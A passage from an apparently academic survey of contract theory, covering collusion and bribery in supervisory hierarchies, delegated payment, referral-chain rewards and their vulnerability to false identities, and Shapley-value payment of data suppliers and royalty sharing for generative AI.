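Mookherjee treats collusion as a serious weakness of the results on loss-free delegation. Two of the three conditions behind those results are vulnerable to it. One is that the top payer must observe the subcontract, which the middle agent and subagent can falsify. The other is that the middle agent must sign before it talks to the subagent, which the top payer can hardly enforce.

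Audits are the obvious defence. If the top payer checks one invoice in ten, the pair keeps 18 on each of the nine unchecked invoices and pays a fine on the tenth, so the fine has to exceed 162 to deter them. An agent with limited liability cannot pay that. The pair may also be able to bribe the auditor.

### Supervisors who can hide evidence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied what happens when the person who checks the work can make a deal with the person who does it. His model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, and his examples include a firm's manager, foreman and worker, and a restaurant's owner, maître d' and waiter.

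In one case, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive, but the supervisor tests a sample. If the principal can observe every payment, it pays the supervisor a flat wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each fault in the sample. If the supervisor and worker can hide payments between them, they do best by reporting whichever result brings in the most money, whatever the sample shows, and sharing the money. The principal then learns nothing and might as well not hire the supervisor. The same happens without hidden payments if the supervisor is a contractor who can sign its subcontract with the worker later, on any terms it likes.

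Tirole points out that this result is extreme because the principal has no other information. If the principal later sees some sign of quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that sign. In the version of the model he published in 1986, the supervisor's evidence is also verifiable, so the supervisor can hide it but cannot invent it. The agent knows whether its job is easy or hard, and wants the principal to believe it is hard. If the supervisor finds proof that the job was easy, it can hand over the proof or say that it found nothing.

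Suppose the proof would cost the agent 50 in pay. The agent will then offer a bribe of up to 50 to suppress it. A bribe usually loses value on the way, because the agent may have to pay it in favours or take trouble to conceal it. Let $k$ be the fraction that reaches the supervisor as value. The best bribe is then worth $50k$ to the supervisor, so if the top payer offers a reward $R$ for proof, the supervisor reports honestly as long as

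$$R \ge 50k.$$

If $k$ is 0.6, the reward must be at least 30. The top payer saves 50 on the agent's pay and spends 30 on the reward, so it gains 20 from each proof. If bribes lose no value in transfer, $k$ is 1 and the reward uses up the whole saving.

The top payer can recover the reward by lowering the supervisor's base wage. If the supervisor finds proof one time in five, it expects 6 in rewards and should accept a base wage 6 lower. This works only if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and can get by on the lower wage when it finds nothing. Otherwise the reward is a real cost to the top payer, like the liability rent paid to an agent without savings.

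The condition also shows why heavy penalties can backfire. An auditor who finds the padded invoice could cost the pair 18 by reporting it, so a reward of 10.8 keeps the auditor honest when $k$ is 0.6. If the top payer adds a fine of 100, the pair stands to lose 118 and the reward must rise to 70.8. Tirole concludes that hierarchies can use only a limited range of incentives and tend to fall back on impersonal rules, which give a supervisor less to offer in exchange for a bribe.

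The top payer can also try to lower $k$. Favours are easier to exchange between people who expect to work together for years, and Tirole suggests that this is one reason for hiring outside consultants and moving civil servants between posts. His evidence that such alliances exist comes mainly from Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and gave management unreliable information. The studies document the alliances well, but they don't show that money or favours held them together, and the foremen may just have sympathised with the people they worked beside.

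An agent may prefer to pay the supervisor not to look at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose looking costs the supervisor 2 and finds proof half the time. The agent will pay up to 25 to prevent it. That bribe is worth 15 to the supervisor, who also saves the 2. Looking must therefore earn the supervisor 17 on average, which raises the reward for proof from 30 to 34. The increase is small when looking is cheap and likely to succeed, and Bac and Kucuksenel find that in such cases the top payer can ignore this kind of bribe.

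Preventing every bribe may not be worthwhile if supervisors make mistakes. In a model by Che, Huang and Zhang (2019), a supervisor sometimes gets a bad signal about an agent who worked hard, and the agent can pay a bribe to have it removed. Agents who can do this need less compensation for the risk of false accusation. But an agent who shirked can also pay to have a bad signal removed, so the best policy depends on how often the supervisor is wrong.

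### Should the top payer authorise what it cannot stop?

Mookherjee presents one possible argument for delegation: if side deals are inevitable, the top payer might as well make them official by hiring one agent and letting it pay the rest. The argument is hard to make precise, as Mookherjee explains, and each of its premises is open to question.

One premise is that the top payer cannot stop side deals. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) describe a scheme that prevents them by giving either the supervisor or the agent information that the other lacks. Bargaining between the two then fails, much as trade fails in a used-car market where only the sellers know which cars are bad. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) consider secret wages that are randomly set to zero some of the time. An agent who has promised a bribe can then claim that it was paid nothing, so nobody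 trusts the promise. However, they doubt that a court could enforce random wages, so the premise may hold in practice even though it fails in theory.

The argument also assumes that an official deal has the same terms as the secret one it replaces. But official contracts are enforceable, so less value is lost and $k$ moves towards 1. The subagent also gets nothing if it refuses a deal under delegation, whereas when the top payer has a contract with everyone, it can refuse the side deal and take what the top payer offers. In an earlier example, a similar standing offer of 25 to the subagent made the middle agent raise its own offer from 10 to 30.

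Finally, delegation does as well as central control only when the top payer would gain nothing by improving the subagent's fallback, a power it gives up by delegating. Mookherjee shows that a version of the revelation principle holds again here. If the same agent proposes the side deal in both cases, central control can never do worse than delegation, because a top payer that deals with everyone can reproduce delegation by offering the subagent nothing.

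Laffont and Martimort's *Collusion and Delegation* (1998) nevertheless found delegation strictly better. According to Baliga and Sjöström, this result applies when central contracts must be anonymous, meaning they cannot treat the two suppliers differently. Delegation avoids that restriction by placing one supplier over the other. Mookherjee also objects that Laffont and Martimort let one supplier dictate the side deal under delegation but have a neutral third party design it under central control. Laffont and Martimort therefore assume the shift in bargaining power, whereas later work derives it from the subagent's option to refuse.

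### The architect and the builder

Baliga and Sjöström study hidden effort. An owner pays for a project that either succeeds or fails. An architect draws the plans, and only the builder can tell from them whether the architect worked hard. No one else can observe the builder's effort. Neither the architect nor the builder has any savings.

Suppose the project succeeds with these probabilities:

| | Builder works | Builder shirks |
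|---|---|---|
| Architect works | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Architect shirks | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Effort costs the builder 10 and the architect 4. With good plans, the builder needs a bonus of 20 for success to make working worthwhile. The owner could ask the builder to report on the plans, then pay the architect 5 if the report is good and the project succeeds, for total bonuses of 25. But the builder earns the same whatever it reports, so any bribe from a lazy architect will buy a good report.

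The owner can avoid this by making the builder the general contractor and paying it 25 on success. The builder then expects to earn 6 if it pays the architect 5 for good plans and works hard, compared with 5 if it saves that payment and lets everyone shirk. Delegation costs the owner exactly the same as honest reporting would have, without requiring any reports.

If the architect's effort instead costs 18, honest reporting would require a total payment of 42.5 on success, but a general contractor would need about 51.4. At 47, for instance, the builder would expect to earn 9.6 by buying good plans and 11.15 by accepting bad ones and working hard itself.

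The owner does better by promising the builder 30 and the architect 17 directly, which also totals 47. With bad plans, the builder would need a bonus of at least 40 to make effort worthwhile. It now has only 30, so its best option is to pay the architect almost 10 of that for good plans. This side deal benefits the owner, but it happens only because the 17 doesn't go to the builder.

The architect can also be the best general contractor. Good plans cut the bonus the builder needs from 40 to 20, so an architect who pays that bonus has an extra reason to draw good plans. Baliga and Sjöström find that this arrangement suits projects where the architect's effort is costly to induce and makes the builder's effort more productive. In this example, the arrangement would cost about 56.7.

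They call all these arrangements "decentralization" because pay depends on the outcome and nobody sends reports. They prove that public reports cannot improve on the best of these arrangements. Mookherjee counts only the general contractor as delegation. By that stricter definition, delegation is the best answer to collusion for a wide range of projects but not all.

### Supervisors with different kinds of knowledge

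Results conflict more sharply in models of hidden costs. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, find that a top payer loses nothing by contracting only with a supervisor and letting the supervisor pay the agent. In their model, the agent's cost takes one of two values, and the supervisor and agent both see a fallible signal of which one it is.

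Suppose the cost is 10 or 30 per unit, and a signal of "probably 10" is right three times in four. A top payer that saw the signal would order less from a high-cost agent after "probably 10" (say 1 unit) than after "probably 30" (say 3 units). A low-cost agent's information rent is 20 times the high-cost agent's order, so it is 20 after the first signal and 60 after the second. When the signal is "probably 10" and the cost is 10, the supervisor and the agent can both report "probably 30". The top payer then overpays by 40, which the supervisor takes.

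To prevent this, when the supervisor reports "probably 10", the top payer can pay it 40 if the agent turns out to be low-cost and charge it 120 if the agent turns out to be high-cost. A supervisor who is indifferent to risk then breaks even on average and no longer gains from lying.

The charge tempts the supervisor to lie about high-cost agents instead, but the supervisor would gain nothing by doing so. Reporting "probably 30" for them would save it 120 one time in four, or 30 on average. But it has to offer its side deal before it knows the agent's cost. If high-cost agents get the larger order, a low-cost agent can pose as one and demand 40 more. That happens three times in four, so it also costs the supervisor 30 on average.

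If the top payer now guarantees the low-cost agent 60 in any case, the supervisor has to match the guarantee anyway, so the lie no longer costs it anything. Because the agent's better fallback makes collusion easier, the top payer has no use for a direct contract with the agent and can delegate without losing money.

A cautious supervisor would want extra pay for accepting a gamble that yields either 40 or −120. This makes supervision more expensive under both arrangements, but Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that the two still perform equally well. They also find that supervisors are most useful when their information is moderately accurate. A supervisor who knows the agent's cost exactly can pay the agent just that amount, and the two then act as a single agent who privately knows the cost.

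Celik (2009), in *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Under a standard condition on the agent's costs, delegating to the supervisor is worse than having no supervisor, but contracting with both the supervisor and the agent is better. In his model the agent can have many possible costs, and the supervisor knows only the range the cost falls in, such as 10 to 20. As Mookherjee explains, such a supervisor buys too little from the agent in order to hold down the agent's rent. The top payer can counter this with a fallback that is better for more productive agents. Agents normally gain by understating their productivity, but this fallback gives them a reason to overstate it. The two motives offset each other, and the supervisor orders more.

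Both models include the option to refuse, but using it helps the top payer only in Celik's. Asseyer (2020) observes that the conclusion about delegation depends on the kind of information each model gives the supervisor. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also note that they let the colluding pair randomise its lies, while Celik does not. They consider it an open question whether their result holds with more than two costs and signals.

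Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) extend the comparison to two producers. Delegating to one of them is always worse than contracting with both, even if they collude, because a supplier who can refuse the side deal forces the other to outsource more to it. Delegating to a manager who knows both suppliers' costs loses nothing, because when group members have no secrets from each other, a better fallback changes only how they divide the money. As before, the manager is worth hiring only when the suppliers' parts complement each other.

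| Study | Agent that would do the paying | What it knows about the others | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | Supervisor | A fallible signal of the cost | None |
| Celik | Supervisor | The range containing the cost | Usually some |
| Mookherjee and Tsumagari | One of two suppliers | Only the odds of each cost | Always some |
| Mookherjee and Tsumagari | Manager | Both costs exactly | None |
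| Baliga and Sjöström | Builder | The architect's effort | Often none |

Mookherjee is unsure why delegation does better in the first and last of these studies than in the one with two suppliers. For the builder and architect, he suggests that an all-or-nothing project may allow less distortion than an order whose size can vary, or that hidden effort may work differently from hidden cost.

Most of these models also assume that the parties can enforce a secret deal as reliably as a legal contract, which overstates the danger of collusion under central control. Another assumption, that a subagent can refuse a side deal and still collect from the top payer with no later consequences, understates that danger. In a long relationship, a subcontractor that turns down the prime contractor may lose future jobs, which would make refusing worth much less than the models imply.

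### The leader who overpays itself

A middle agent can also favour itself without any bribe, by keeping too much of the budget. Buffa, Liu and White (2022), in *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts*, ask why a top payer would ever allow this. In their model, two agents work on a project worth 1 if it succeeds, and the probability of success is

$$e_1^{\alpha_1}e_2^{\alpha_2},$$

where $e$ is an agent's effort, which costs it $e^2/2$, and $\alpha$ is its skill. Each agent's effort is more productive when the other works harder, so each wants to know that its partner has a good bonus.

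Private contracts make it hard for the top payer to credibly promise both agents high bonuses. Once one agent believes the promise, the top payer gains by quietly offering the other less. Both agents anticipate this and work less. If the top payer instead gives one agent the whole budget and lets it pay the other, that agent at least knows both bonuses.

The leader takes advantage of its position. It keeps a share of $1-\alpha_S/2$, where $\alpha_S$ is the subagent's skill, so it never takes less than half. With skills of 0.8 for the leader and 0.7 for the subagent, their formulas give:

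| | Public contracts, top payer divides | Private contracts, top payer divides | Private contracts, leader divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Leader's share | 53% | 55% | 65% |
| Subagent's bonus | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Chance of success (index) | 259 | 100 | 128 |
| Top payer's profit (index) | 143 | 100 | 110 |

Output rises even though the leader's share is too large. The larger budget alone would raise the chance of success by 39 per cent, and the uneven split lowers that higher chance by only about 8 per cent. Even the subagent gains, because it receives its smaller bonus more often. These gains would not justify delegation if contracts were public, since the top payer could then commit to the terms in the first column. Delegation also does not help every team: with skills of 0.5 and 0.4, the leader keeps 80 per cent, and delegation cuts the top payer's profit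 by about a tenth.

Buffa and colleagues also find a benefit of delegation that doesn't depend on the leader seeing more. When the less skilled agent's contract is public with or without delegation, a top payer that sets both bonuses overpays that agent, because its public bonus encourages both agents, while the more skilled agent's hidden bonus encourages only that agent. If the top payer promised the more skilled agent a larger bonus, the less skilled agent would expect it to cut that bonus in secret. But a leader in charge of the budget will predictably pay itself well, which assures the subagent that the leader has a strong reason to work. When both agents are highly skilled, the resulting split can be closer to the ideal than the top payer's.

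An agent that overpays itself has therefore not necessarily captured the budget, since the top payer may have chosen the arrangement knowing what the leader would do. The top payer should still choose the leader carefully, and in this model it should always choose the more skilled agent, because that agent takes a smaller excess and its effort responds more to what it takes.

Large firms often pass bonus money down in stages. An earlier version of the work, *Private Compensation and Organizational Design* (2021), cites Credit Suisse, where the board set the bonus pool, the chief executive's team split it among divisions, and division heads split their portions among business units. The example shows that delegated pay exists, but a bank might delegate simply because its board cannot judge thousands of employees.

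Which teams benefit from delegation is less certain. The 2021 and 2022 versions recommend it when the agents are skilled enough and similar enough. The final version, *Privacy and Team Incentives* (2024), recommends it when the agents' skills differ enough, provided that contracts are opaque enough and output is sensitive enough to effort.

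## Referral chains and the problem of false identities

So far we have assumed that the top payer knows whom to hire. If it needs rare information and doesn't know who has it, it can promise its contacts a reward for an answer and let them pay their own contacts for help. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this in 2005 as a "query incentive network".

Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues (2007), in *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, set out the model. The network is a tree with the top payer at the root, and each person in it knows the answer with probability $1/n$, so $n$ measures how rare the answer is. Someone who knows the answer hands it back and keeps the whole reward. Someone who doesn't can offer their own contacts a smaller reward. Passing an answer up costs each person 1. A middle agent with a promise of $r$ from above, who offers $s$ to those below, therefore expects

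$$(r-1-s)\,P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the chance that an answer comes back from below.

A larger offer leaves the middle agent with less, but it also gives the contacts enough to pay contacts of their own, so the question travels further. Suppose everyone has three contacts and one person in ten knows the answer. A middle agent with a promise of 10 has these choices:

| Offer to contacts | People the question reaches | Chance of an answer | Middle agent keeps | Expected gain |
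|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 72% | 7 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 39 | 98% | 5 | 4.9 |

It offers 2, although an offer of 4 would almost guarantee an answer. This is double marginalisation again, and the top payer has to overcome it at every level. In this network, the top payer must promise 4 to reach 39 people, 11 to reach 120 and 432 to reach 363. The last step costs so much because a middle agent gains almost nothing by paying for a wider search when its contacts already find an answer 98 times in 100.

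Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the reward needed for a given chance of success depends sharply on $b$, the average number of contacts. If $b$ is above 2, the reward grows only with the logarithm of $n$, in line with the number of levels the question must cross. If $b$ is between 1 and 2, it grows as a power of $n$, which is exponential in the number of levels. When answers are rare, each further level multiplies the chance of success by about $b$. In equilibrium, the extra reward for each new level is then roughly $1/(b-1)$ times the extra reward for the level before, plus 1. These increments level off when $b$ is above 2 but grow faster and faster when it is below 2. For a very rare answer, reaching ten levels requires a promised reward of 18 if everyone has three contacts, but 350 if they have one and a half on average.

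Arcaute and colleagues proved that the threshold at 2 holds regardless of how the number of contacts varies from person to person. The threshold disappears if the top payer will accept a failure rate of only $1/n$, because the reward then grows as a power of $n$ even in well-connected networks.

In 2012, Cebrian and co-authors analysed split contracts, in which people agree on shares instead of fixed sums. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes these contracts as giving the person with the answer a set reward and each recruiter on the path a fraction of what their recruit gets. Selfish play does less damage under split contracts. For any $b$ above 1, they have an equilibrium in which the cost grows only with the logarithm of $n$ if the chance of success is fixed. The cost of near-certainty still grows as a power of $n$.

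### The balloon contest

The model for split contracts was a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held on 5 December 2009. The agency moored ten red weather balloons at public sites across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, a task that a senior intelligence analyst had called impossible by conventional methods.

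The winners explained their payment rule in *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Pan and colleagues, 2011). They set aside $4,000 per balloon and promised $2,000 to the first person to report its position, $1,000 to whoever had invited the finder, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, $250 to the person before that, and so on. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang, Cebrian and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which Alice invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, Carol invites Dave, and Dave spots a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250, and the remaining $250 goes to charity. Each inviter gets half as much as the person they invited, so the total stays below $4,000 however long the chain is.

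The team fixed these shares, so Carol could not offer Dave $500 and keep the rest, as a middle agent in a query incentive network could. The contest therefore tested delegated recruiting, but it provides little evidence of what recruiters would have paid if they had set the shares themselves.

The rule gives people a reason to recruit, whereas a flat prize of $4,000 for the finder would make every new recruit a rival. In *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010), an earlier version of the team's account, Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues consider an unfavourable case in which someone on the team is sure to find the balloon and everyone is equally likely to be the finder. If 100 people are already searching, inviting Dave slightly lowers Carol's own chance, which costs her about 20 cents on average, but gives her a 1-in-101 chance of $1,000, worth about $9.90. They prove that it is an equilibrium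 for everyone to invite all their friends, as long as nobody can keep the news from half the population.

*Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (2020) also finds that the MIT rule rewards inviting, and treats the rule as a weighted form of the Shapley value. The ordinary Shapley value would give Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave $1,000 each, since the news would not have reached Dave without the other three. The MIT rule gives more weight to people closer to the balloon in the referral chain.

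The team started with four people and signed up almost 4,400 in about 36 hours (Tang and colleagues put the final number above 5,000). The recruits formed 845 referral trees, so roughly four in five people joined through someone else's link. The largest tree had 602 people, and the deepest had 14 levels.

One contest can't show that the payment rule caused the win. The Georgia Tech team promised its winnings to charity, recruited about 1,400 people and found nine balloons. George Hotz, who had more than 35,000 followers on Twitter, found eight, half of them by trading with other teams. A group of information schools paid nobody and identified five balloons from public posts alone. These teams also differed in when they started, how much press they got and how they checked reports. Checking mattered a lot, because only 30 to 40 of the more than 200 sightings sent to MIT were accurate, and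 some were deliberate fakes. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not designed as an experiment, which limits comparison with other teams.

A randomised test gave a less favourable result. *Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding* (Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues, 2014) studied 412 people who had signed up to support a cancer charity's campaign. Each person was randomly given one of four offers: no reward for recruiting, one point per recruit, three points per recruit, or the balloon-style series of one point, a half, a quarter and so on.

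| Reward for recruiting | Participants | New sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 5 |
| 1 point | 104 | 6 |
| 3 points | 103 | 24 |
| 1 point, then ½, ¼ … | 103 | 2 |

None of the new recruits recruited anyone else, so nobody earned rewards for indirect referrals. The points also counted only towards a charitable donation, and one participant brought in 8 of the 24 sign-ups in the three-point group. This is weak evidence about cash prizes, but it suggests that people may respond more to a larger reward for their own recruits than to the promise of a reward for strangers recruited further down the chain.

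### Inventing a recruiter

The MIT rule has a loophole. Dave can open a second account, invite it himself, and report the balloon from that account. He then collects $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the finder's recruiter. Carol is now one step further from the finder, so she gets $500 instead of $1,000.

Dave's extra $1,000 comes from everyone above him. Carol loses $500, Bob $250, Alice $125 and the charity $125. With $m$ false recruiters, Dave collects

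$$4{,}000\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{\,m+1}}\right).$$

| False recruiters | Finder gets | Real recruiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $500 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $250 |
| 3 | $3,750 | $125 |
| Limit | $4,000 | $0 |

Recruiters can do the same. If Carol puts a false account between herself and Dave, she collects both $1,000 and $500. Data suppliers have a similar incentive when a buyer's payments depend on the number of accounts.

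Pickard and colleagues had pointed out the loophole by 2010 but found no successful attack using it in their data. They suggest that the contest may have been too short for people to notice it. Payment also required a social security number, which makes a false recruiter much harder to invent. A scheme that runs for years and pays anonymous accounts would lack both protections.

### Rules that make false identities unprofitable

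Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, give a simple test for such rules. Let $x(j,n)$ be the pay of the $j$th person on a path of $n$ people, counting from the top payer. The rule is Sybil-proof, meaning that nobody on the path gains by posing as several people, exactly when

$$x(j,n)\;\ge\;x(j,n+1)+x(j+1,n+1)$$

for every position and length. Checking one extra identity is enough, because an attack with many identities is a series of single steps. The MIT rule fails because the finder's $2,000 is less than $1,000 plus $2,000.

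Their own rule passes by cutting everyone's pay as the path gets longer. For a budget $B$ it pays

$$x(j,n)=\alpha^{\,n-j}(1-\alpha)^{\,j-1}B.$$

With a budget of $4,000 and $\alpha$ set to 1/3, each recruiter still gets half as much as their recruit:

| People on the path | Pay, from the first recruiter to the finder | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $1,333, $2,667 | $4,000 |
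| 3 | $444, $889, $1,778 | $3,111 |
| 4 | $148, $296, $593, $1,185 | $2,222 |

A finder with one real recruiter gets $2,667. If the finder invents another, the two accounts get $889 and $1,778, which is $2,667 again.

Dave, at the end of a path of four, now earns $1,185 instead of $2,000. Any rule that pays everyone on the path and leaves no profit in false identities must pay a finder less as the path lengthens. Otherwise, the finder could lengthen the path and collect the recruiter's pay as well. But Dave would then earn more, $4,000, by signing up directly instead of through Carol's link. Under the MIT rule he had no reason to do that, because the finder earned the same at any depth. Rules that protect against false identities therefore give people a reason to bypass their recruiters, unless the top payer can tell who told whom.

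Chen and colleagues show that the fixed-payment contracts of Kleinberg and Raghavan are also Sybil-proof. A finder already keeps the whole sum on offer, so it gains nothing by inventing a recruiter. A middle agent that invents a recruit only keeps a larger margin, which it could do openly by offering less, and would already have done if that were worthwhile. The proof covers choosing among several answers by a random choice at each fork in the tree, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether it extends to choosing the nearest answer. Delegated payment thus handles false identities better than the MIT rule does, but the top payer pays for all the margins.

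To lower that cost, Chen and colleagues propose a "direct referral" rule, which pays the finder and the finder's immediate recruiter well and everyone else on the path a minimum of 1. However many accounts a person opens, only one of them can be the immediate recruiter. The recruiter's bonus also shrinks the further down the path the recruiter is, so adding a false account lowers its owner's bonus.

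Suppose a question can travel four levels, and recruiters at levels one, two and three earn bonuses of 30, 20 and 10 respectively. The finder receives 1 plus the bonuses for their own level and every later level, so a finder at level two receives 31. If that finder adds one false recruiter, they report from level three and collect a bonus of 20 and a finder's reward of 11, which also total 31. If they add two, their three accounts collect 20, 10 and 1, for the same total.

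For any $b$ above 1 and a sufficiently rare answer, the expected cost of this rule grows no faster than $h^2$, where $h$ is the number of levels the top payer wants to reach. This holds even when the top payer wants the highest chance of success the network allows, whereas the costs of fixed payments and split contracts then grow as a power of $n$. If the network is a single line of people, the cost of the rule grows no faster than $nh^2$, and under mild assumptions no Sybil-proof rule is cheaper.

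The guarantee holds only in equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each person's best strategy if the others are honest too. It also fails if people know in advance where the answer lies, because someone who knew it was several steps below them could open extra accounts and collect the minimum payment on each.

### Why no rule stops both kinds of cheating

People on a path can also pose as fewer people than they are. Dave can give the balloon's position to Carol, who reports it as her own find and privately pays him a share of the reward. Under the MIT rule, this would cut their joint reward from $3,000 to $2,000. Under the rule of Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, a pair gains nothing, but all three people on a path of three can raise their joint reward from $3,111 to $4,000 by posing as one.

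Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable if everyone on the path must be paid. The proof uses only paths of one, two and three people. Suppose a lone finder gets $f$. On a path of two, the recruiter gets $d$ and the finder gets $e$. On a path of three, the payments are $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order, ending with the finder.

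1. A lone finder must not gain by posing as two people, so $f\ge d+e$.
2. Neither person on a path of two may gain by posing as two, so $d\ge a+b$ and $e\ge b+c$.
3. Together these give $f\ge a+2b+c$.
4. Three people must not gain by posing as one, so $f\le a+b+c$.

Both can hold only if $b$ is zero or less, which leaves the middle person unpaid. In the example above, the three colluders gain $889, which is the middle person's pay.

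A top payer can still choose how much of each kind of cheating to tolerate. Tang and Zhang propose the rule

$$x(j,n)=\frac{\alpha^{\,n-j}}{(1+\alpha)^{j}}\,B,$$

under which one false identity always pays, but the gain is limited and eventually disappears as the number of identities grows. They put the most anyone can reach at twice their honest pay. The table compares three rules, each set so that a recruiter gets half as much as their recruit, and shows how cheating changes the pay of those who do it:

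| Rule | One false identity | Two false identities | Two people pose as one | Three people pose as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT team | +50% | +75% | −33% | −43% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Zhao | 0 | −22% | 0 | +29% |
| Tang and Zhang | +10% | −6% | −9% | +7% |

Tang and Zhang argue that groups of more than three are hard to organise, because members have to make deals with people other than their own recruiter and recruit. That is plausible for strangers who met through a link on Twitter, but less so for friends, and referral schemes work by getting people to invite their friends. At the setting in the table, three people are already enough to gain by colluding. Raising $\alpha$ makes collusion harder by increasing the number of people it takes, but it also makes more false identities profitable. The right setting depends on whether the top payer finds it easier to check that accounts belong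 to different people or to detect secret deals between them.

### Many contributors and a fixed budget

In all these schemes, one person has the answer. But a top payer that wants thousands of labelled pictures needs many contributors, and it may have only a fixed sum to divide among them. Zheng, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets*, sort contributors into layers by their distance from the top payer. The mechanism divides the budget among the first layer in proportion to work done, but it also counts the top payer as a contributor with a made-up amount of work. The top payer's share goes to the next layer and is divided in the same way, except that each person's work now counts as a fraction of all the work done so far. Everyone below the first layer then passes a set fraction of their pay to whoever invited them.

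In their example, the budget is 100, the top payer's made-up contribution is 20, and the fraction passed up is a fifth. Eight people each do 10 units of work:

| Layer | People | Money available | Pay per person before transfers | Final pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 100 | 20 | 20.5 to 22 |
| Second | 3 | 40 | 5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| Third | 2 | 25 | 2.5 | 2 |

The remaining 20 stays unspent, though the unspent share shrinks towards zero as the total amount of work grows.

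Recruits cannot reduce their recruiter's basic pay, because the recruiter's layer is paid first. Zheng and colleagues report that people do best under this rule by working at full capacity and inviting everyone they can, and that the rule also prevents false-identity attacks. In the example, a first-layer contributor who invited two of the second-layer workers earns 22. If she did half of her work under the name of a false recruit, her two accounts would earn about 16 together, because the second account would be paid from a smaller pot. If both accounts were in the first layer, they would earn 22 together, the same as one account.

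As with the Sybil-proof rules for a single answer, the protection comes from paying less at greater depth, but here the difference is very large. A third-layer contributor gets 2 for the same work that earns more than 20 in the first layer. If that contributor could join the first layer without an invitation, they would earn about 17. Zheng and colleagues assume this is impossible because the top payer reaches only its own contacts and everyone else has to wait for an invitation. A public sign-up page would break that assumption.

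## Paying data suppliers by measured contribution

Paying by the amount of work suits jobs such as labelling pictures, where each unit is worth about the same. It works poorly for training data, because ten scans of a rare disease may improve a medical model more than ten thousand ordinary scans. Data valuation is an attempt to pay each supplier for how much its data improves the model.

A model builder can use Shapley values to divide revenue among its data suppliers. The builder first chooses a measure of how good a model is, such as its accuracy on a set of test questions. It then trains a separate model on every possible group of suppliers' datasets and scores each one. From these scores it calculates each supplier's Shapley value, which is the average improvement the supplier brings over all the orders in which suppliers could join. Finally, it divides the suppliers' part of the revenue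 in proportion to these values.

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent without any supplier, 70 with A's data, 60 with B's and 75 with both. A adds 20 points if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 17.5. B adds 10 or 5, so its value is 7.5. A therefore receives 70 per cent of the amount set aside for suppliers, and B receives 30 per cent.

A rule called leave-one-out takes less computation because it compares the full model only with models that lack one supplier's data. Here it credits A with 15 points and B with 5. It fails when datasets overlap. In the earlier example of a product worth 90, A and B hold identical data and the builder needs only one of them. Removing either supplier changes nothing, so leave-one-out pays both zero. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, prefer the Shapley value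 partly because duplicates are common in training data.

### What the calculation costs

The number of groups doubles with every extra supplier, so with twenty suppliers the builder would have more than a million to score. The usual shortcut is to add the suppliers one at a time in many random orders and average the improvement each one brings. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as much training. For a large language model, even a few dozen extra training runs would cost more than most suppliers could earn.

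Wang and colleagues therefore expect their scheme to work best with a few owners, each with enough data to matter. They also suggest calculating shares for a small sample of sales and scaling up. The result is accurate only if an item's price is unrelated to whose work went into it. If pictures in one painter's style sold for twice the usual price, the sample average would underpay that painter. A newer method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids retraining by estimating the values during a single training run.

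Small suppliers fare worst because their shares may be both tiny and distorted by randomness in training. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) calls the exact calculation infeasible in most realistic settings and instead estimates how a model would change without a given dataset. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing data, but when they determine payment, a supplier who disputes one has no easy way to check it.

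### Royalties for generated pictures and text

A generated painting has no right answer to score it against. Wang and colleagues propose a "Shapley Royalty Share" that depends on how likely a model is to produce the item the customer chose. For an item $x$ and a group of copyright owners $S$, they define

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)},$$

where $p_S(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under a model trained on the group's works as well as public-domain material, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is its probability under a model trained on public-domain material alone. Suppose A's works make a passage of text 100 times as likely, B's make it 10 times as likely, and the two together make it 1,000 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, A contributes twice as much as B. If the customer pays $1 and the developer sets aside 30 cents for owners, A gets 20 cents and B gets 10.

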